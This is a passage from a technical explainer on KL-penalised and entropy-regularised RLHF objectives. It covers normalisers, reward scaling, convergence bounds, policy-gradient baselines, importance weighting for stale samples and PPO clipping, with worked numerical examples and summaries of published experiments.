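The forward KL can be used in two ways, and the normaliser cancels in only one of them. As a penalty on distance from the reference policy, it defines a new target, and λ(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. As a measure of distance from the existing target, KL(target || policy), it contains Z(x). Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) studied this second use for several divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Their training works like reinforcement learning with a pseudo-reward that depends on the ratio of the target's probability to the policy's. Up to constants, the pseudo-reward is log(target/policy) for the reverse KL and target/policy for the forward KL. Z(x) therefore subtracts a constant from the reverse-KL pseudo-reward but divides the whole forward-KL pseudo-reward.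 Wang and colleagues point out that this approach requires an estimate of the normaliser.

For a single prompt, dividing by the wrong positive number changes only the size of the forward-KL gradient. But one network has to learn from many prompts, and then Z(x) sets their relative weights. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, use the loss

−E[ ( exp( r(x, y)/beta )/Z(x) ) log policy(y | x) ]

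where the average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The division makes the expected weight of each prompt equal to 1. Without it, the weight would be Z(x), and adding 5 to one prompt's rewards with beta equal to 1 would make that prompt count 148 times as much. The same shift has no effect on the gradient of J, however many prompts share the network.

Lin and colleagues also describe a case in which the normaliser carries useful information. They train a model that answers questions about images, and they mix two reference policies, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. Each has its own normaliser, Z_fast or Z_slow. When the mixture gives them equal weight, the share of the target that comes from the fast policy is

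Z_fast(x)/( Z_fast(x) + Z_slow(x) )

Suppose beta is 0.5, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and long reasoning reduces the reward by 0.5. If both policies always answer an easy question correctly, the fast policy's share is 73%. If the fast policy always fails on a hard question and the slow one always succeeds, the fast policy's share falls to 27%. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a question multiplies both normalisers by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged, but calculating the shares still requires the ratio of the normalisers.

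Regression on single responses also needs Z(x), because only a second response to the same prompt can cancel it. Gao and colleagues give this as their reason for using pairs. Without log Z(x), the regression in the example would require fitted probabilities of 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which no policy can have.

Comparing responses to different prompts leaves a difference of two normalisers. For response a to prompt x and response b to prompt w,

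r(x, a) − r(w, b) = beta × (difference of log-ratios) + beta [ log Z(x) − log Z(w) ]

A second prompt could have the same reference probabilities as the example but rewards of 5, 6 and 7. The target's log-ratio for C would be 0.973 on both prompts, although C's reward is 2 on the first and 7 on the second. Someone using log-ratios to pick the best responses across prompts would therefore treat the two C responses as equally good.

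Measuring a single policy's distance from the target also requires log Z(x), although the difference between two policies' distances doesn't.

### Scaling rewards changes the target

Subtracting the average reward for each prompt shifts all of that prompt's rewards equally, so the target distribution doesn't change. Some training methods also divide by s(x), the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt x. This replaces r/beta with r/(s(x) beta), so each prompt has its own effective beta, s(x) beta. The KL penalty is then weakest, relative to the original rewards, on the prompts where those rewards vary least.

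The table compares the example with a prompt whose rewards are ten times closer together. The rewards have standard deviations of 0.781 and 0.078 under the reference policy.

| Rewards for A, B, C | C's target probability, unscaled | Effective beta after scaling | C's target probability, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.529 | 0.781 | 0.621 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.621 |

Scaling removes the distinction between a large improvement and a negligible one. This may be reasonable if units of reward aren't comparable across prompts, but it discards information if they are.

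The effect is stronger when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is the square root of p(1 − p). With beta equal to 1 and no scaling, the target succeeds 73% of the time when p is 0.5 and 2.7% of the time when p is 0.01. With scaling, the figures are 88% and 99.6%, so the target does better on the prompt where the reference policy almost always fails.

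These figures assume a fixed standard deviation. If training recalculates it from the current policy's responses, the effective beta changes with the policy, so each prompt no longer has a fixed target. Dividing both the reward and the KL penalty by the same fixed s(x) would leave the target unchanged, because it multiplies J for that prompt by a constant. It would still change the prompt's weight in training when many prompts share one network.

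## What does an entropy term add to the KL-penalised objective?

An entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, and it weakens the reference policy's influence on the target. The term arises when the goal is to match the plug-in model, exp(r/gamma)/Z_plug. That model assumes that human choices reveal the target's own probabilities. The term can be useful when few responses are possible, but with long text it can favour gibberish, because nearly all possible strings are gibberish. Developers therefore still need the KL penalty.

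### From the reverse KL to an entropy bonus

Write r for the fitted reward. The log-probability of a response under the plug-in model is r/gamma − log Z_plug(x), so

KL(policy || plug-in) = E[log policy(y | x)] − E[r]/gamma + log Z_plug(x)

The first term on the right is minus the policy's entropy, H(policy). Multiplying by −gamma and rearranging gives

E[r] + gamma H(policy) = gamma log Z_plug(x) − gamma KL(policy || plug-in)

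Since Z_plug doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the left-hand side minimises the reverse KL to the plug-in model. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), which presents the same framework as *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, then adds the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy:

J_ent(policy) = E[r] + gamma H(policy) − beta KL(policy || reference)

When gamma is zero, the objective with the entropy term is the standard objective J of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When beta is zero, its maximiser is the plug-in model.

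To find the maximiser in general, we collect the terms that contain log policy:

J_ent(policy) = E[ r + beta log reference(y | x) − (beta + gamma) log policy(y | x) ]

This has the same form as before, with beta + gamma multiplying log policy, so the earlier algebra gives

J_ent(policy) = (beta + gamma) log Z_ent(x) − (beta + gamma) KL(policy || target)

target(y | x) = reference(y | x)^(beta/(beta + gamma)) exp( r(x, y)/(beta + gamma) ) / Z_ent(x)

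where Z_ent(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. It's as hard to compute as the other normalisers, and it drops out of the optimisation for the same reason.

The entropy term changes the target in two ways. It divides the reward by beta + gamma instead of beta, which reduces the effect of reward differences. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which *Beyond RLHF* calls prior smoothing. Suppose the reference policy makes one response a million times as likely as another. If beta and gamma are equal, the exponent is one half, and the ratio falls to a thousand before the reward is taken into account.

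The table shows the target in the three-response example, where the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| beta | gamma | Exponent on reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.320 | 0.430 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |

Adding an entropy term while keeping beta at 1 makes the target more even. In the last three rows, beta + gamma is 2, so the reward has the same weight and only the reference policy's influence differs. Moving weight from the KL penalty to the entropy term raises the probability of C, which the reference policy rarely produces.

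The exponent follows from a more general formula. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers an objective with several reference policies and a KL penalty for each. Its maximiser is a weighted geometric mean of the reference policies, multiplied by the exponentiated reward and normalised. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the entropy term is a KL penalty towards a second reference policy that is uniform over strings.

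### Does ordinary RLHF have to underfit or collapse?

*Beyond RLHF* presents the entropy term as a solution to the dilemma described earlier, in which the RLHF policy stays tied to the reference policy if beta is fixed and collapses if beta shrinks as the data grow. With the entropy term, beta can shrink as data accumulate, just as the influence of a regulariser does in most of statistics, and the policy still converges to a full distribution.

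A small simulation with ten prompts and ten possible responses to each illustrates the argument. The target and the reference policy are separate random draws, both close to uniform. The simulated annotators follow the assumed choice rule with gamma equal to 0.5, and the number of comparisons ranges from 32 to 65,536. The experimenters tuned beta for each method at each sample size and gave the entropy method the true value of gamma. As the number of comparisons grew, the entropy method's forward KL to the target approached zero, while RLHF's levelled off above zero.

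This follows from the algebra, because when r is gamma times the log of the target, RLHF's optimum is proportional to reference × target^(gamma/beta), and no choice of beta removes the reference policy from that product. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, the lowest divergence RLHF can reach is about 0.0045, half that of the untrained reference policy. The experiment therefore confirms what follows from the choice rule, but it does not test whether people follow that rule.

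The dilemma disappears if people judge only improvements on the reference policy, a possibility raised earlier. Beta is then part of the target's definition, just as gamma is under the other rule, so there is no reason to shrink it as the data grow. RLHF with that beta converges to the target, but the entropy method with beta set to zero no longer does. In the three-response example, if the true value of both coefficients is 1, the entropy method would give C a probability of 0.665 instead of 0.529.

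The KL-regularised objective also has convergence guarantees. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* cites a 2024 result by Zhao and colleagues that the shortfall in this objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. *Beyond RLHF* dismisses such guarantees as tautological, because they show convergence to an objective's optimum without explaining why anyone should want that optimum. The criticism is fair, but the guarantee in *Beyond RLHF* also depends on an assumption about the target. The dilemma is a good reason to add entropy only for someone who already believes that the target is exp(r/gamma).

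### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem in *Beyond RLHF* covers the case where beta is zero. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average over prompts of KL(target || policy) ≤ c [ log(P/δ)/n + (C/gamma²) log(M/δ)/n ]

Here P is the number of candidate policies, M is the number of candidate rewards, C is the coverage coefficient for the models those rewards define, and c is a constant discussed below. The bound is O(1/n), so ten times as many comparisons make it ten times smaller. It holds under these conditions:

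- People choose according to the assumed rule, and gamma is known.
- The target is one of finitely many candidate policies.
- For every candidate policy and every response, the log-probability is within a fixed distance B of its average over the data's responses.
- The candidate policies include every plug-in model that a candidate reward defines.
- Training finds the exact optimum on the prompts in the data.

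The first part of the proof shows that a reward fitted to n comparisons predicts choices with a squared error of order 1/n. It then converts this into an error in the reward and uses the coverage coefficient to extend it to the target's responses. An error in the reward also changes the normaliser Z_plug, but the proof bounds that change by the reward error. The second part shows that a policy which matches the plug-in model on all n prompts probably matches it on most others, since there are only finitely many candidates. The first part also seems to need a condition that the paper doesn't list, which is that the target is one of the plug-in models. Otherwise the best available reward could still be wrong.

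The constant c grows exponentially with B. With gamma at 0.5, the full expression in the proof multiplies C log(2M/δ)/n by about 160,000 when B is 1, and by about 2 × 10^44 when B is 10. For text, B has to be far larger. If all log-probabilities lie within B of an average, no response can have a probability above exp(2B) divided by the number of responses. There are about 10^249 strings of 53 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the target gives some sensible response a probability of 10^−53, or one in ten per token, B must be at least 226. The theorem establishes that the method is consistent for a finite set of responses, but its bound is useless at any realistic amount of data. The paper lists this exponential dependence among the things to improve.

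*Beyond RLHF* also uses the theorem to explain why RLHF often outperforms DPO. Its bound for a DPO-like method multiplies the coverage coefficient of all the candidate policies by log P, while the reverse-KL bound pairs coverage with the class of rewards, which may be much smaller than the class of policies. This explanation is plausible because the reverse-KL method trains on the policy's own responses and uses the stored pairs only to fit the reward, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error is smaller.

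### The summarisation experiment

The paper's experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with human-written summaries, and Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human ones on more than 600 test posts. The table gives the mean win rate and standard deviation over three random seeds, along with the mean KL divergence from the reference policy. Each method derived from the assumed choice rule appears below its standard counterpart. Preference likelihood applies the choice rule directly to the policy's probabilities, and preference distillation trains the policy to reproduce the choices that a fitted reward predicts.

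| Method | Win rate, 2.8B (%) | KL, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B (%) | KL, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 64.4 | 55.6 ± 0.5 | 54.5 |
| Preference likelihood | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 31.4 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 24.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 25.7 | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 28.4 | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 29.1 |
| RLHF | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 24.9 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 24.4 |
| Reverse KL (RLHF plus entropy) | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 25.9 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 24.1 |

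The entropy term raised the win rate by 1 point on the smaller model and 2 points on the larger one. These differences are about 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance with only three runs per method. The fitted reward rose from 2.95 to 3.03 on the smaller model and fell from 7.85 to 7.77 on the larger one.

Even a clear win would be weak evidence for the theory, because the experiment used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and an entropy coefficient of only 0.01. If these coefficients apply to whole responses as in the formula, the exponent on the reference policy is 0.83, so the target is much closer to RLHF's than to the plug-in model that the theorem describes. The settings also list 53 tokens as both the minimum and the maximum length, which would prevent the entropy term from making responses longer.

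The large gap between DPO and RLHF isn't a clean test of the theorem's explanation either. The experimenters trained DPO and preference likelihood for one pass over the data, which took three to six hours on four GPUs. They trained the other four methods for about 8.5 passes, which took two and a half days. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 for the first two methods and 0.7 for the other four.

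### Why long text is a problem

Suppose every reward lies between −5 and 5, and gamma is 1. Each string then adds at least exp(−5) to Z_plug. If responses can have any length, there are infinitely many strings and the sum is infinite, so the plug-in model doesn't exist. A limit on length makes the sum finite, but there can still be so many nonsense strings that together they get most of the probability, even if each has a low reward.

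As a rough estimate, suppose that a sensible text could continue with any of ten tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. There are then 10^100 sensible responses of 100 tokens and about 10^470 responses in all. For the sensible ones to receive at least half of the plug-in model's probability, their reward must exceed that of the nonsense by about 852 gamma, or 8.5 gamma per token. The reward model would need a gap of 8.5 with gamma at 0.01 and 852 with gamma at 1, although it was probably never trained on comparisons that involved random tokens.

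The reference factor fixes some of this. Suppose that at every position the reference policy splits 99.9% of its probability equally among ten sensible tokens and the other 0.1% equally among 50,000 nonsense tokens. The table shows the target distribution when all rewards are equal and responses are 53 tokens long.

| Coefficients | Exponent on reference | Chance of nonsense at each token | Responses with no nonsense |
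|---|---|---|---|
| gamma = 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| beta = 0.05, gamma = 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.3% | 50% |
| beta = gamma | 0.5 | 69% | about 10^−27 |
| beta = 0 | 0 | 99.98% | about 10^−196 |

With equal coefficients, sensible responses need a reward advantage of about 62(beta + gamma) to make up half of the target. This is 6.2 if both coefficients are 0.05, and 124 if both are 1. A small entropy coefficient is therefore fairly safe alongside a larger KL coefficient, but one equal to the KL coefficient relies heavily on the reward model giving nonsense much lower scores.

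When gamma is zero, the reference probabilities sum to one over all lengths, so any reward with an upper bound gives a finite normaliser. A positive gamma removes that guarantee. In the example, an exponent of 0.83 multiplies the total weight by about 1.5 for each extra token. If the reference policy stops with a probability of 2% at each position, this growth easily outweighs the chance of stopping, and the sum diverges again unless long responses lose enough reward. With a length limit, most of the target's probability falls on responses near the limit.

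### Matching preferences exactly

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, arrived at the entropy term from a different goal, a policy whose probabilities are exactly proportional to exp(r). A model trained on a population split 70–30 between two answers would then give those answers in the same proportions. The KL penalty prevents this. If the reference policy is split 90–10 in favour of the majority's answer, the target with beta equal to 1 is split about 95–5. When the reference policy nearly always chooses one of the two answers, so does the target, an effect they call preference collapse.

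They then asked which regulariser would give the right proportions. Suppose the objective adds h(p) to the reward of a response with probability p. At the optimum,

r + h(p) + p h′(p) = constant

The desired policy satisfies r = log p + log Z, so h(p) + p h′(p) must equal −log p plus a constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of p h(p), and integrating both sides gives

h(p) = −log p + C1 + C2/p

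The two constants don't affect the optimum, because p × C2/p is the same for every response. Only −log p remains, and its average is the entropy, so the required objective is J_ent with gamma = 1 and beta = 0.

On real text, this objective produced the failure that the counting argument predicts. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token of its text. Lower values usually indicate more natural writing. OPT-1.3B, a small model, had a perplexity of 2,344 after training with the entropy objective and about 7 after training with the KL penalty. The gap was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, which scored 7.15 with the entropy objective and 5.48 with the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the enormous number of meaningless strings, some of which the reward model may score too highly.

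Their remedy reintroduces the reference policy as a filter. The objective uses the entropy term where the reference probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty where it is below. In theory, responses above the threshold keep probabilities proportional to exp(r), whatever the threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5. Almost no long response has a probability that high, so the rule presumably applies to single tokens, which the theorem about whole responses doesn't cover.

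The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with a regularisation coefficient of 1. The mismatch is the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two responses and the choice probabilities that the reward implies.

| Training | Mismatch | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
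| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The filtered method reduced the mismatch by 29%, and by 41% on OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. It therefore comes closer to what it was designed to achieve, although the KL-penalised objective was never designed to reduce this mismatch. Responses more than doubled in length, and with the lowest threshold they averaged 256 tokens, apparently the limit. Reported entropy fell, even though the method is supposed to raise it. The reported figures must be per-token averages, because a response of 108 tokens with a perplexity near 5 would have a total entropy far above 1. Multiplied by length, entropy rises from about 113 to between 143 and 218, because the responses are longer even though they vary less at each token.

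### Removing the reference policy altogether

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether entropy can replace the KL penalty during training on the policy's own samples. They also used TL;DR and Pythia models, this time with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. To stop the policy from gaining entropy through length, they divided the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|, and trained on

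r(x, y) − (gamma/|y|) log policy(y | x)

The change also alters the target, which is now exp( |y| (r − λ)/gamma ) up to a constant factor, where λ(x) makes the probabilities add to one. As with Dumoulin and colleagues' length-dependent gamma, λ no longer cancels when comparing the probabilities of responses of different lengths. The benefit is that the reward gap needed to outweigh nonsense no longer grows with length. In the earlier example with ten sensible tokens out of 50,000, the gap is 8.5 gamma for the whole response instead of 8.5 gamma per token.

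Even so, training was unreliable. The main failure was overoptimisation, in which the fitted reward keeps rising while response quality falls. At a learning rate of 10^−6, where the KL-penalised runs were stable, the entropy runs overoptimised with every coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün then lowered the learning rate to 10^−7. The 1B model became stable and beat its starting point, but it did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so entropy wasn't what stabilised it. The 6.9B model was also stable at that rate, but the 2.8B model overoptimised with all six coefficients, from 0.01 to 0.5, and never beat its starting point, even at 5 × 10^−8. In *Beyond RLHF*, a model of the same size won 73% of comparisons with an entropy coefficient of 0.01, but that run also had a KL penalty.

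Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy bonus's lack of a restoring force. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows whenever the policy gives its own responses less probability. Entropy does pull the policy towards the uniform distribution over strings, but that doesn't help a policy that has started to exploit errors in the reward. Their measurements fit this account. The entropy bonus fell in stable runs and rose in overoptimised ones, and the divergence between successive versions of the policy kept increasing. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly didn't prevent the failure on the 2.8B model.

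They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised variety. At the higher learning rate, this stabilised the 1B model, and a coefficient of 0.05 performed about as well as the KL penalty. No coefficient gave a stable improvement on the 2.8B model. Entropy therefore seems to contribute to the failure on the smaller model, but the missing reference policy seems to matter more, given the 2.8B result. Each configuration was run only once, so the pattern across sizes, with the middle model doing worst, could partly be chance.

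## How is the objective maximised from the policy's own samples?

J_ent is an average over too many responses to list, so training estimates its gradient from a few samples. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest. The estimate must account for how changing the parameters also changes which responses the policy produces.

### Deriving the gradient

Define the return of a response as

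G(x, y) = r(x, y) + beta log reference(y | x) − (beta + gamma) log policy(y | x)

J_ent is the average return, or the sum over all responses of policy(y | x) G(x, y). Writing ∇ for the gradient, the product rule gives two terms:

∇J_ent = sum of G ∇policy + sum of policy ∇G

Since ∇policy = policy × ∇log policy, the first term equals E[G ∇log policy]. In the second term, only the log policy inside G depends on the parameters, so the term equals −(beta + gamma) E[∇log policy]. This is zero, because

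E[∇log policy] = sum of ∇policy = ∇(sum of policy) = ∇1 = 0

The result is the score-function gradient:

∇J_ent = E[ G(x, y) ∇log policy(y | x) ]

The vector ∇log policy is the score, the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) traces the method to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. The formula uses only the reward and the two models' log-probabilities, so it doesn't require the normaliser.

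In the three-response example, suppose the policy stores one number per response, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The gradient for each logit is then the response's probability times the amount by which its return exceeds the average. Let beta be 1 and gamma 0, and start at the reference policy. The log-ratios are all zero there, so each return equals the reward.

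| Response | Probability | Return | Return minus average | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.26 |

Adding these gradients to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.375, 0.349 and 0.276, and raises J from 0.700 to 0.867. If every reward rises by 5, the average return also rises by 5 and the gradients stay the same. At the target, all three responses have a return of log Z = 1.027, so no response is better than average and the gradient is zero.

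### Why a sampled entropy bonus can have no effect

Adding −log policy(y | x) for a sampled response to the objective and letting software differentiate it does not estimate the entropy gradient, even though entropy is the average of that value. The software treats the sampled response as fixed and returns −∇log policy, which averages to zero. In the example, C's logit receives −0.8 when the sample is C, which happens 20% of the time, and +0.2 when it is A or B. These contributions cancel on average and add only noise.

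The true entropy gradient at the reference policy is −0.168 for A, 0.052 for B and 0.116 for C, and following it makes the distribution more even. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains the same error for the KL penalty. An average can change because the averaged quantity changes or because some responses become more frequent, and differentiating a sampled value captures only the first effect. For entropy, the whole gradient comes from the second effect. The score-function formula includes it by treating −log policy as a fixed number and multiplying it by the score. Çağatan and Akgün implemented their entropy term this way. Practitioners call the plain log-ratio in the return the K1 estimate of KL, and its alternatives, K2 and K3, need separate treatment.

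Another option is to compute the entropy of each next-token distribution exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the gradient of this entropy with respect to a token's logit as −p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy.

A correct gradient doesn't guarantee better results. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that ordinary entropy bonuses help language models little, and attributes this to there being a huge number of possible responses, few of them good. Its remedy is to measure entropy over a smaller set of tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

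### Baselines

Because the score averages to zero, we can subtract a baseline b from the return without changing the average gradient, provided that b doesn't depend on the sampled response:

E[ b ∇log policy ] = b × 0 = 0

The baseline does change the noise. At the reference policy, without a baseline, the one-sample estimate of the gradient for C's logit has a standard deviation of 0.68. Raising every reward by 5 increases this to 2.67 but leaves the average at 0.26. Subtracting the average return reduces the standard deviation to 0.40 in both cases. With the higher rewards, training without a baseline would need about 45 times as many samples for the same precision.

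Sampling several responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of the average return, which isn't known exactly. The leave-one-out baseline for each response is the average return of the others. The responses are independent, so this baseline satisfies the condition. The mean of the whole group doesn't, because it includes the response's own return, but Han and Hu show that the resulting error is harmless. With k responses, using the group mean only multiplies the update by (k − 1)/k, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset. For example, with returns of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the last response exceeds the group mean by 1.25 and the mean of the others by 1.67, which is 4/3 as much.

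Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, uses the group mean. As *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes, every token in a response then receives the same credit. GRPO also usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the target as described earlier.

A learned value function, a network that predicts the remaining return from an unfinished response, can provide a different baseline for each token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the policy and value function share most of a network and the value function is trained to minimise its squared prediction error. Its predictions can be wrong without biasing the gradient, as long as training only subtracts them from the sampled return. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that a value function must stay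 accurate as the policy changes, while sampling groups is slow when one attempt at a task takes minutes.

### The training loop

One round of training on fresh samples has six steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model or answer checker.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token under the policy and the reference policy.
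4. Combine the reward and log-probabilities into a return for each response.
5. Subtract the baseline from each return.
6. Multiply the differences by the scores, average the results and update the parameters.

The loop then starts again with new samples. Sampling is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas a single pass through a model gives the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response. Software usually carries out the last step by differentiating (G − b) log policy(y | x), treating G − b as a constant.

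Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used leave-one-out baselines to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10^−6.

Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale recipes from 2025 that successfully trained reasoning models without it. If gamma is also zero, the return is just the reward, and the same loop no longer has a full distribution as its target. Training may still stop long before the policy collapses.

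### How to credit tokens with the penalty

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T. Implementations therefore usually apply a penalty of beta ℓ_t at each token and add the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. With gamma at zero, the score-function formula multiplies every token's score by the full return, r − beta(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T).

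Token t can't affect the penalties before it, so those act as a baseline and average to zero. Dropping them reduces the noise and leaves token t with

r − beta( ℓ_t + … + ℓ_T )

Some implementations also drop the later penalties and credit token t only with ℓ_t. This changes the result, because each token affects the text that follows and therefore how far the policy later departs from the reference policy.

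For example, suppose a response begins with D or E, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and beta is 1. After D the reward is always 1. After E there are two endings, which the reference policy finds equally likely, with rewards of 0 and 2. The target distribution gives E a probability of 0.61, but if each token receives only its own penalty, training converges to 0.68. In both cases the policy chooses the better ending 88% of the time after E, which incurs a KL penalty of 0.33. Crediting each token with only its own penalty omits this later penalty when setting the probability of E, so it overestimates the value of E. An entropy bonus that sums exact token entropies has the same flaw if it ignores how each token affects later entropy.

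Tang and Munos tested the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts. Training reduced the KL divergence faster when each token's credit included later penalties, and faster still when they reduced the noise by using leave-one-out baselines or dropping earlier penalties. The two models started far apart, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary reward training, where the policy stays closer to its reference.

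Methods still differ in whether they include penalties from later tokens. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent methods that do, Future-KL and Proximal KL, but its own method uses only the current token's penalty.

### What stale samples do to the estimate

The derivation assumes that samples come from the current policy. Large systems often break this assumption to keep their hardware busy. Some machines generate responses while others update the network, so the policy may change several times before a long response is finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates by which the sampling policy is out of date, from policy drift, the distance between the sampling policy's token distributions and those of the current policy.

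Even at zero lag, generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they use different numerical methods. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this mismatch has the same structure as staleness and accumulates over long responses.

Call the distribution that produced the responses the sampler. Importance weighting corrects for the mismatch by giving each response the weight

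w(y) = policy(y | x)/sampler(y | x)

The average of w G ∇log policy over the sampler's responses equals the correct gradient, provided that the sampler can produce every response the policy can. The denominator of w must be the probability the sampler used, so *FlashREINFORCE* stores it with each response. *Stale but Stable* (2026) finds that the measured variance is higher with these stored values than with values recomputed by the training software, because recomputing hides part of the mismatch.

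The weight of a whole response is a product of token ratios, so small differences compound. As a rough estimate, suppose the log ratios are independent across tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a few large weights dominate the average, and 1,000 responses give about as much information as 82 fresh ones. At 4,000 tokens, 1,000 responses give less information than a single fresh one.

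Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio, ρ_t. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the text before it, which still comes from the sampler, or the text after it, which determines the reward. Han and Hu show that token weights give the gradient of a linear approximation of expected reward around the sampler. The approximation is good only while the policy stays close to the sampler.

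### PPO clipping and capped weights

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the RLHF and entropy results in *Beyond RLHF*, discourages the policy from moving too far from the sampler. Let A_t be token t's advantage, which is its return minus its baseline. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where clip limits ρ_t to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops below 0.08. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct it. Clipping removes the incentive to move further from the sampler, but it doesn't pull the policy back, and it puts no limit on the total distance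 from the reference policy over many rounds.

Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, so a token with an extreme ratio still contributes, but less than it would without the cap. IcePop, which the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using to train a language model, drops such tokens. Both methods reduce variance but introduce bias. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in a token increases.

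Capping the weights also makes the update sensitive to constants in the reward. In the three-response example, suppose the policy has reached the target but the samples still come from the reference policy. C's weight is then 0.529/0.2 = 2.65. With full weights, the average update is zero even if we add a constant to every reward. With a cap of 2, adding 5 to every reward changes the average update to C's logit by −0.30, so training would make C less likely even though the policy is already at the target.

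According to Han and Hu, subtracting the group mean fixes this for whole-response weights but generally not for token weights. Score centering fixes it for token weights by subtracting, at each position, the average weighted score over the tokens the sampler might have chosen.

Centering doesn't correct the later text, so Bai and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampler. With capped weights, their method did best on all six of their agentic tasks, such as using tools and playing games. But this penalty has a different purpose from the one in J_ent, because its reference changes whenever the sampler does. If each round reached its exact optimum over whole responses, k rounds would have the same effect as dividing beta by k, so each further round would bring the policy closer to collapse.

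*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that corrections based on capped weights sometimes only postponed a collapse in training. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy may help. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle with increasingly stale samples, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with the log-ratio in the return remained stable. The penalty's gradient was still biased because their token weights didn't fully correct for the sampler. Zhang avoids importance weights by fitting the policy's log-ratios with regression, but this brings the normaliser back into the calculation.

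## Which estimate of the KL penalty gives the right gradient?

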